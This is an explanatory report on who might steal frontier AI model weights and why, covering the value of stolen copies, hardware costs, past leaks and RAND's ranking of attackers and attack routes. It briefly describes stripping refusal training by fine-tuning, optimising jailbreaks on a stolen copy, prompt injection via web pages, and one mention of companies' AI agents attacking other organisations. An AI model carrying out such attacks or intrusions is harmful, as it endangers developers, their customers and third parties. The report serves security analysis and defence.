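# Who would try to steal frontier AI model weights: criminals, insiders, rival companies and states

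## What does a thief gain from a copy of a model's weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as a file. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models to themselves and sell access, so customers can send the model questions but never hold a copy. Anyone who has a copy and enough of the right computer chips can run the model without the company's knowledge or consent. People who work on AI security worry most about the theft of frontier models, which are at least as capable as any other model of their time. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models matter here mainly as a free alternative to a stolen model.

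### From training to a file

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a general-purpose AI model as a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. In a language model, text enters the network as numbers, each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, and the network outputs a score for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training software compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, works out how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes, repeating the process across trillions of tokens. Later rounds train the model to follow instructions,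 reason at length and decline dangerous requests, also by changing the weights.

Developers spend most of the money before a model's weights are finished. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, for data, specialised staff and computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, and the figures leave out salaries and buildings.

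Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, because the software has to compute the corrections as well as the prediction. Running the model needs about two per weight for every token it reads or writes. So a model trained on 10 trillion tokens (a round number, for illustration) would have to process another 30 trillion before running it had used as much computation as training it did. No single user comes near that. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported prices from tests on a simulated corporate network in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A run of 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated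 $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices to customers. A thief with few users would get less work out of each chip and pay more per word, but the total would still be far below hundreds of millions of dollars.

That gap is the basic reason to steal weights. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together. The architecture contains much less information than the weights and is harder to protect, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights file. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, says in an interview that a thief also needs some knowledge of machine learning, but he considers all of these requirements minor compared with the work of producing the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to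 steal frontier AI models*).

### Customer access, distilled answers, insights and weights

The simplest way to use a frontier model without stealing its weights is to become a customer. A customer gets the model's full abilities, but the developer can monitor conversations, refuse requests, raise the price, close the account or withdraw the model.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which produces a partial copy. It requires a large volume of customer access to the original model and a model of one's own to train. Just Security reports a view from the Brookings Institution that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs approach American performance with far less computing power.

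A third target is what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights study, includes ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it faster or getting better answers out of it. Such techniques are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Insights are also easy to pass on. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, while some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code and others fit into a few sentences that an employee could let slip at a party.

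Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the value of stolen weights and research insights depends on the thief. Weights give "immediate, deployable capability", so a thief can run, adapt and benefit from the model without doing any research. An insight helps a thief build better models, and can remain useful in every later generation. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. A rival who had learned of it before publication would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Some insights are therefore more valuable strategically than any single model, but only to an actor with the chips, data and engineers to act on them. Anyone else would have to sell the insight or use it to close some narrow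 gap.

The argument seems right, and it distinguishes fairly well between what different thieves would want. A group that could never train a frontier model could use the weights but would have little use for the training recipe. A large AI company, or a state with one under its influence, may want the recipe more. In practice, a thief may not have to choose, because an attacker who got as far as the weights has probably picked up many of the developer's algorithmic secrets on the way, according to Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that its author calls hastily written.

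### What a thief could do with the copy

The most commonly discussed use of stolen weights is running the model without safeguards or monitoring. Much of a developer's protection runs on its own servers, including misuse monitoring, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and the ability to ban users. AISI points out, writing about open-weight models, that these measures require control over access to the model. A thief can avoid them by running the model elsewhere. The effects of training the model to refuse harmful requests are stored in the weights, but AISI says this training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has them. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, in this case on examples in which the model complies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could then distribute the unconstrained version at scale.

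A thief can also fine-tune the model for purposes the developer would not have agreed to, such as adapting it to a language, a weapons programme or a body of intercepted messages. A copy is unusually useful for distillation, which means training another model to imitate it. The developer can't cut off the thief's access or cap the number of questions, and the thief can record the model's score for every possible next token, whereas a paying customer generally sees little more than the text the model generates.

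Banerjee expects stolen weights to reveal the model's architecture but not much else about the developer's methods, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case, a thief might get trade secrets simply by asking the model for them. A reader replying to Banerjee's post doubted that the training data would include such secrets, but thought the weights might give clues about the rest of the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. None of them offers a test, so how much the weights reveal is an open question, and the answer probably varies a lot from model to model.

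The obvious choice for a thief who cannot use the copy is to sell it. Banerjee guesses that a state racing to build advanced AI might pay $100 million or more, though the figure is not based on an actual sale. Banerjee also gives reasons to doubt it: similar models are free to download a few months later, a public service built on the copy would not make money, and the file contains few research secrets. As with any stolen data, the seller can also keep a copy and sell it again, so a buyer who pays for exclusive possession cannot be sure of getting it.

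A thief can publish the weights without finding a buyer or having the chips to run the model. This would suit someone who believes models should be open or who wants to hurt the developer. Nobody can recall the file once thousands of people have downloaded it. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because being known as the thief would do serious diplomatic damage and a developer can make its model recognisable, for instance by training it to give a distinctive response to a secret passphrase.

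A thief could also threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays. The thief would need only the file and some proof of having it. Ransom has the same weakness as a sale, because the developer cannot check that the thief has deleted the weights after being paid.

A thief can also use the copy to develop attacks on the original model while the company is still selling it. With the weights, software can calculate which changes to a request make the model more likely to give an answer it is supposed to refuse, and can try millions of variations without any monitoring system detecting them. A request that works on the copy has a fair chance of getting past the original's refusal training, although the filters around the commercial product may still catch it. An attacker might use this method against the developer's customers, for example by planting text on a web page that misdirects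 an AI agent reading it.

### How much hardware the copy needs

All of a model's weights have to be in fast memory while it runs, so the size of the file sets a minimum number of chips. Suppose a model has one trillion weights, a realistic size, stored at two bytes each. The file is 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, so running one copy takes at least 15 accelerators (chips built for AI work) with 141 gigabytes of memory each. That leaves about 115 gigabytes for the temporary data the model stores for each conversation. These chips usually come eight to a server, so in practice a thief would need two servers, or 16 accelerators. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per accelerator, they would cost about $1,150 a day.

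Real models can be larger. The investor Tunguz lists two from July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion. At two bytes a weight, Kimi K3 would need 40 accelerators. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, would cut that to ten but make the model somewhat worse. Either way, a well-funded gang or a small company could afford to run one copy of a frontier-sized model, provided somebody would rent it the machines.

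Running a public service would take far more hardware. Suppose that one copy can answer 100 people at once. If a million people are waiting for an answer at the same moment, the service needs 10,000 copies, which would require 160,000 accelerators and cost over $4 billion a year at the same assumed rent. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not make money by undercutting OpenAI, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. About 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity is in the United States and 14 percent is in China, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites.

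Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that this could make stealing weights for large-scale use much less attractive. If training stayed at roughly the level of GPT-5 while the computing power spent on each answer grew a hundredfold, a thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay the larger cost of running the model. The theft could still appeal to someone who wants only a few very good answers, say on obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and can afford a high cost for each. Ord notes that using more computing power per answer would also bring more models to a dangerous level of performance. Some of those would presumably be open-weight models, so this thief might not have to steal anything.

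The table divides the uses on this basis. The division is a judgement based on the hardware and skills involved, not on known cases.

| Use of the copy | Small group | State or large company |
|---|---|---|
| Running it without safeguards | A few demanding tasks | As many tasks as its chips allow |
| Retraining it | Removing refusals, modest adaptation | Also heavy retraining, and use as a teacher for its own models |
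| Studying the maker's methods | Little use without a model to build | Useful, most of all to a lab near the frontier |
| Selling it | Possible, if it finds a buyer | Little need |
| Publishing it | Easy | Easy, but costly if traced |
| Ransom | Possible | Only for a state that steals for money |
| Finding weaknesses in the version in service | Possible with skilled people | Possible |

A copy of the weights does not include the software around the model. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, developers train their models inside particular programs for getting work done, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A thief who runs the weights with a simpler set-up may therefore find them less capable than the public product until someone rebuilds the missing software.

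### How fast the copy loses value

A stolen model competes with open-weight models that anyone can download for free. Its added value to a user depends on how much better it is than those models, and that advantage shrinks as open-weight developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the gap using an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability. For *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, published in May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked back to the last time when no model was significantly better. On average, that was four months earlier.

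The earlier a thief steals a model, the longer it stays ahead of free alternatives. That lead lasts about seven months if the theft happens three months before release, about four if it happens on release day, and about two if it happens two months after release. Models that a company is still using only internally are therefore more attractive targets.

Four months is probably an underestimate. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of its data, which is a generous test. Requiring a strictly higher score gives six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies hold back some of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post comparing public and private benchmarks, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost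 a factor of two. For hacking, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives six to seven months as of October 2026. Together, these estimates suggest a lead of four to eight months. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

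That fits badly with some of the stronger claims about theft. Nevo said in 2024 that stealing models might give an attacker years of advantage, and *AI Security Priorities* says theft could erase years of technological lead. An attacker that can download a model as capable as last winter's frontier models is not years behind in what it can run. An advantage of years becomes plausible if leading open-weight developers stop publishing, or if the thief takes insights as well as weights. Someone with only a home computer has to wait longer, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

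An average over many benchmarks can hide a single ability that matters more than the rest. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since testing began, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat them on the usual schedule. Nevo worries mainly about abilities like this. If a model can help someone do something terrible, he argues, it can still do so after its maker has released a better one. He is right, but once an open model can give the same help, the stolen copy adds nothing to the danger. The theft takes away the time before that happens, which AISI regards as the window in which defenders can prepare.

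A few months may also matter much more if AI speeds up AI research itself. Banerjee imagines a company with an unreleased model that makes its research five times faster. A rival that stole the model and used it for four months would complete research that would take twenty months without AI, a gain of sixteen months. If the best open model already tripled the rival's speed, it would have completed twelve months' worth without the theft, so the gain would fall to eight. These multipliers are invented, and a real thief would probably fall short of them because running copies of the stolen model would use chips needed for experiments.

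Banerjee concludes that a lagging country could leapfrog its rivals far more easily by stealing a model's weights, but that may overstate the advantage. The company that lost the model still has it and gets the same speed-up from it. It also has its own methods and, if it is American, most likely more chips. The thief would stop falling further behind, but would need more computing power or better ideas to overtake the company. Still, a government that expects the next year or two of AI research to determine who leads might spend a great deal just to stay level.

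## Have frontier weights ever been stolen?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a leading AI company and taking a frontier model's weights. However, Meta and the French company Mistral each lost control of a strong model that they had already shared with people outside the company. A much smaller company, NovelAI, reported a break-in, after which its image model spread online. A hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in 2023, apparently without reaching any weights.

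### Two leaks by people with permission

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, in early March, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread from there. Meta has not publicly named the person. The most likely source is an approved researcher, or someone who got the files from one, because many people outside Meta already had legitimate copies and a break-in would have taken a lot of effort for little gain. So the LLaMA weights were probably leaked, though nobody has proved it.

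The Mistral case is clearer because the company explained it. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and other users noticed that its answers resembled Mistral's. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He blamed an employee of an early-access customer and described the model as an old, compressed one.

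How much we can learn from these cases about the theft of frontier models depends partly on how capable the models were. RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and cites press reports on Mistral and LLaMA, but doesn't say which is the arguable one. Both seem arguable. OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model than LLaMA, less than two weeks after the LLaMA link appeared. A headline in RAND's notes describes the Mistral model as "nearing" the performance of GPT-4, which was ten months old by then.

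In both cases, the leaker probably didn't have to defeat the developer's security. The developer had already handed over a complete copy of the weights, which then stayed safe only if everyone who held them was careful. A company that sells access without handing over the weights avoids this problem, so these leaks are poor evidence of how well OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could resist an intruder.

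### The break-in at NovelAI

Anlatan runs NovelAI, a service that generates stories and images. In October 2022 the company announced that somebody had broken into its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The company's software and image model soon circulated online.

Anlatan's later copyright complaints document the loss. On 30 November 2022 Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to take down a repository (a project's folder of files) because it linked to "leaked proprietary software" and contained a copy of the company's server code. According to the complaint, the original was in a private repository that the user had no permission to enter, and Anlatan had caught the same user once before distributing its "model and development code". The complaint also listed more than 20 copies of the repository under other people's accounts. *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, a discussion page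 on Hugging Face, reproduces part of another complaint, about the distribution of leaked NovelAI "checkpoint" files. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, so this complaint is the most relevant to whether weights were stolen. Hugging Face also received a complaint, and its public list, *takedown-notices*, has an entry for NovelAI dated 22 November 2022.

These documents show that the weights leaked and that Anlatan, their owner, objected. They don't explain how the files left the company, so the only evidence of a break-in is Anlatan's own announcement. There is no obvious reason to doubt it, since a company gains little by falsely claiming that its security was breached.

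This is therefore the best example of stolen weights on the public record, but it is far from the theft of a frontier model. Anlatan was only 16 months old at the time. It had made its image model by further training Stable Diffusion, whose weights another company had already published, so the thief gained Anlatan's refinements rather than the product of a vast training run. The case does show that somebody will take lightly defended weights and give them away, and that the owner then has little hope of getting them back. Nearly two months after the break-in, Anlatan was still pursuing copies on a single website.

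### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In the best-known break-in at a frontier company, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, and The Star also ran it as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not enter the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, and nobody has reported that weights were taken. The break-in counts as a theft of algorithmic insights, though nobody has said publicly which ones were stolen or how much they were worth.

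Two anonymous sources supplied this account, including the reassuring part about the systems the hacker did not reach. Fortune (2024) repeated the story and credited the Times, so its article is not independent confirmation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former technical program manager at OpenAI, provided some support on the record, having alluded to the breach on a podcast. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. A spokesperson said that his concerns did not lead to his departure and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work, but she did not deny the breach in the comments the Times printed.

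OpenAI's response matters more here than what the hacker took. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private person who wasn't working for another country, so they did not treat the breach as a national security matter. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later because people talked to a reporter. A company that keeps quiet about a stolen conversation might still disclose the theft of weights, which are worth far more. Still, the case shows that a frontier developer can know about a serious intrusion for over a year without outsiders hearing of it.

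### Letters and warnings in 2025 and 2026

No confirmed theft of frontier weights has come to light in the past two years either. The prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding concerned trade secrets about Google's AI computing infrastructure. In the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the companies' own AI agents attacked other organisations.

Representative Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. In the French version of her Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (2026), Alper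 reports that there are only a few known cases in which malicious actors are said to have stolen weights, but she does not list them. The Chinese embassy and the companies had not responded when Reuters published, and any answers the companies have since given Khanna do not appear to be public.

Others in Washington have focused mainly on defences. In a letter to AI companies released on 30 April 2026, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked how they vet staff, how they detect insiders who misuse their access, and whether they believe they can robustly secure their weights. At a hearing that month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said of the country as a whole, "We are not in a position to safeguard our model weights", according to an account by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party). In July, former officials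 told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). These warnings make a theft more plausible, but none of them is a report of an actual theft.

American officials and experts mostly attribute China's progress in AI to causes other than stolen weights. At the April hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said leading AI researchers had consistently told him that it came from distilling American models and having access to American computing power. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted" from American models, the usual term for distillation. None of the five headline findings in its joint report mentions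 stolen weights, but the report also has a classified annex that the public cannot assess.

Chinese companies have collected millions of answers from frontier models through customer accounts. They would have less reason to do this if they could run a stolen frontier model, so it is modest evidence that they don't have one. It is much weaker evidence against theft by an intelligence service that kept its copy secret, even from companies.

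### How much the silence proves

The public learned about all three sets of weights because somebody posted them. Users recognised the Mistral model because they could download it and question it, which nobody can do if a thief keeps the file on a private computer. The victim doesn't notice anything missing either, because the original is still in place and the product works as before. Unless the company detects the intrusion or the copying, it may have nothing to investigate.

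RAND says that most advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced attackers who stay inside a network for a long time, go undiscovered for years. Language models have only been an obvious target since about the end of 2022, so an operation that began in 2025 could easily still be running. If a stolen model stays ahead of free models for four to eight months and the company takes two years to find the intruder, the model will have lost most of its value by the time the company discovers the theft, and the company will have little to gain from announcing it.

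Even a detected theft may stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, and the experts were talking about attacks on all kinds of targets, not AI companies in particular. Counting undetected attacks would make the public share even smaller. A government that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect the source that revealed it, and a company may do so to avoid alarming customers and investors.

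Some things make a theft harder to keep secret. Employees talk, as they did at OpenAI, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. American companies have also publicly accused Chinese rivals of distillation, and stealing a model would be a much more serious accusation. But it would also be more embarrassing to make, because distillation uses a product open to any customer, while a theft of weights means the company's security failed.

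A small calculation shows how much all this matters. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at the public record, that there is a 30 percent chance that a theft of frontier weights has already happened. Call that chance *p*, and call *d* the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the chance that a theft has happened is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

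If the starting chance of a theft is 30 percent, then 30 of 100 imaginary histories include a theft and 70 don't. If one theft in five becomes public, the lack of news rules out 6 of the 30, leaving 24 hidden thefts among 94 histories, or about 26 percent. If four in five become public, it rules out 24, leaving 6 among 76, or about 8 percent. So the same lack of news should largely reassure someone who thinks thefts usually come out, but barely change the estimate of someone who thinks they usually stay secret. With the same starting chance, nearly nine in ten thefts would have to become public for the chance of a hidden theft to fall below 5 percent.

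The 30 percent is only an illustration, and the starting estimate matters a great deal when *d* is low. Someone who started at 5 percent and expected one theft in five to surface would end at about 4 percent. After looking at the record, that person would still disagree with someone who started at 30 percent almost as much as before.

The value of *d* also depends on the thief. Anyone who publishes the weights reveals the theft, and a criminal who demands a ransom has to tell at least the victim. For thieves who publish, *d* is close to one, so the absence of public reports is good evidence that none of them has yet succeeded against a leading company. For a capable state that wants the model for its own use, *d* could well be below one in five, and lower still for a theft in the last few months. The absence of reports therefore gives very little reassurance about states.

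## How capable are the attackers, and which routes are open to each?

We can learn little from past cases about what capable states have done, so the next best evidence is expert judgement of how such operations work. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) collected this for RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They sorted attacks into five categories by size and skill, listed 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, and estimated how often each category would succeed with each method.

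### Five sizes of operation

RAND calls the categories operational capacity 1 to 5, or OC1 to OC5. They mark points on a continuous scale, and attackers in each category can do everything that those in lower categories can.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
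| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the company |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure but no access; an insider has far less skill and money but real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
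| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The categories rank operations, so the same attacker can appear in several. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. US figures make this plausible. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents the Washington Post obtained, and the Pentagon allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. A $1 billion operation would use more than a quarter of that $3.7 billion, although a state could spread the cost over several years.

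The same goes for criminals. A skilled gang that sends identical bait to thousands of companies is running an OC1 or OC2 operation against each of them, even if it could do more by concentrating on one. An AI company therefore needs to know both who an attacker is and how badly they want its weights.

The budgets for the upper categories look small because they cover only the operation itself. Ten million dollars for 100 people over a year comes to $100,000 each, which would barely pay their salaries. But a state has usually bought or built its tools already, and reusing them costs little. Nevo and colleagues therefore think that adding up the market prices of an attack's parts is a misleading way to estimate what it would cost a state.

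OC3 includes two different kinds of attacker. Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and industrial spies have skill and money but start outside the company. Insiders misuse their legitimate access and may not know how to hack. RAND groups them together because a company would have to invest about as much to defend against either, even though the necessary measures overlap only partly.

That makes sense for planning defences, but it is awkward for describing attackers. For each attack, RAND's OC3 estimates refer to whichever member of the category is best at it. Taken together, they describe an attacker with both a gang's skills and a senior researcher's access. A gang could gain that access by bribing a senior researcher, but most OC3 attackers would be weaker than the estimates suggest.

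### Nine groups of routes

RAND calls each way of getting closer to the weights an attack vector. An attacker would usually chain several together to steal the weights. RAND listed a vector if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully, or if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely. It also included a few because several experts said that real cases existed but were not public. It sorted the 38 vectors into nine groups, which overlap a good deal.

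The most familiar group of attack routes is running unauthorised code, which means exploiting a software flaw to make a computer follow the attacker's commands. Often the software's maker has already released a fix, but the victim has not installed it. The breach of LastPass, a password storage company, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years, but the employee had not updated the program.

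Zero-days are harder to get because they are flaws that the maker does not yet know about. They sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the product. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's entire budget and the most expensive would exceed an OC3 attacker's, though attackers can also find zero-days themselves. Earlier RAND research found that half of zero-days stay hidden from outsiders for at least five years after a developer of attack tools discovers them.

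RAND treats a large stock of zero-days as a separate attack route, because a company with several layers of protection may withstand an attacker who has two but not one who has fifty. States can build up such stocks through law and policy. Nevo and colleagues report that China requires people who find flaws to tell the state before they tell the maker, and that the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use.

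Attackers can also get in with someone else's credentials, meaning passwords, keys and other proofs of identity. They may trick an employee into giving them up (social engineering), guess a weak password, or find one left in the open. In one survey, 57 percent of employees said they wrote passwords on sticky notes. Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, used such methods to get into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung.

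Undermining the access control system takes more skill, because the attacker has to defeat the mechanism that checks identities or encrypts data. The CIA and West German intelligence did it by secretly owning Crypto AG, a company that sold encryption machines, and weakening its products. Bypassing the system by finding data it doesn't protect is much easier. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that allowed more than the company intended. An AI company could make a similar mistake with a checkpoint left over from training or a researcher's forgotten temporary copy.

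Some routes exist only because the target is an AI system. An attacker might exploit flaws in machine-learning software, tamper with its components, or write a prompt that causes an AI application to run harmful code. RAND also includes distillation, although a distilled model has its own weights. It includes extraction too, which means working out the original weights from the model's answers. Researchers with ordinary customer access have extracted one part of several OpenAI models, the table of numbers that represents each token. RAND's experts disagreed about extracting a whole model, which some considered very easy and others obviously infeasible.

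Another group of routes gives attackers access to data and networks that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. It includes wiretapping and crossing an air gap, the separation between a sensitive network and the internet. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that had crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. The separation also isn't always complete. One expert told RAND that unintended communication between classified networks and the internet happened about 300 times a year.

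The same group includes side channels, which reveal secrets through a computer's physical traces, such as electricity use, sounds or radio emissions. Many experts think side channels leak information far too slowly to extract a whole model, but an attacker could use one to obtain the key that unlocks an encrypted copy.

Physical attacks range from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the site. The equipment can be cheap. Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

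Supply chain attacks reach the company through the equipment, software or services it buys. The thieves who stole customer data from the American retailer Target in 2013 first broke into a firm that serviced its heating and air conditioning, then used that firm's access to Target's network. RAND lists this case under stolen credentials, which shows that its categories of attack overlap.

The last group, human intelligence, works through people. An attacker may bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired.

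### What the experts thought each attacker could do

Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had previously worked at such companies. Six came from national security agencies, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts first estimated how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker. The researchers then showed them draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person.

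The scores are a rough consensus, which RAND describes as a "center of mass" of opinion, rather than a true average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, so some scores may rest on a few opinions. RAND ignored experts' claims that an attack was infeasible for a category of attacker that had already carried it out.

Nevo and colleagues scored the chance of success from 1 to 5. A 1 means up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40, a 3 means 40 to 60, a 4 means 60 to 80, and a 5 means more than 80. These ten vectors separate the attackers most clearly.

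| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure extra copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using single zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with code the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or otherwise recruiting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
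| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Crossing an air gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Social engineering works for almost every type of attacker, and even amateurs succeed with it about half the time. Zero-days, tampered code and bribery mainly separate organised groups from lone hackers. For bribery, a crime syndicate gets the same score as a state running a standard operation, presumably because money works much the same whoever offers it. Placing a candidate on the staff and getting past physical controls separate states from everyone else, but even states can depend on these routes only when the operation is a top priority.

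According to RAND's (2024) press release on the study, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 percent chance.

Of the 38 attack vectors, none has an estimated chance of success above 60 percent at OC1, while two do at OC2, 13 at OC3, 18 at OC4 and 29 at OC5. The largest increases are from a lone professional (OC2) to an organised group (OC3), and from a state's routine work (OC4) to its top priorities (OC5). The increase from OC3 to OC4, which people tend to think of as the line between criminals and states, is smaller. That may be partly because OC3 includes insiders, which raises its scores.

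States do have some routes nearly to themselves. According to RAND, eight vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The study's own scores actually give nine:

- secretly building a weakness into a security product
- extracting a model's weights from its answers
- side channels
- getting past physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- an armed break-in
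- a military takeover
- placing a candidate
- using leverage over the organisation

RAND's summary gives the number as "about a dozen". The discrepancy changes little, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single score.

RAND's scores also assume an average technology company with widely available protections, equivalent to SL1, the lowest of RAND's five levels of defence. If an attack targets a particular defence, such as an air gap, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. Frontier AI companies are presumably better protected than the average technology company, so the scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against them.

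Success means completing one step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, so taking over an employee's laptop counts only if it leads towards them. The scores also reflect whether attackers would be willing to try. An armed break-in gets only a 2 at OC4, probably because a major intelligence agency would decide that the theft wasn't worth the risk, not because it couldn't find armed people. Scores like this could rise quickly in a crisis, even if the attacker's abilities stayed the same.

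### From one step to a theft

RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", which is too strong if the attacker can keep trying. At the top of that band, each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 89 percent. A 2 percent chance per attempt also scores 1, but ten attempts would then have only about an 18 percent chance of producing a success.

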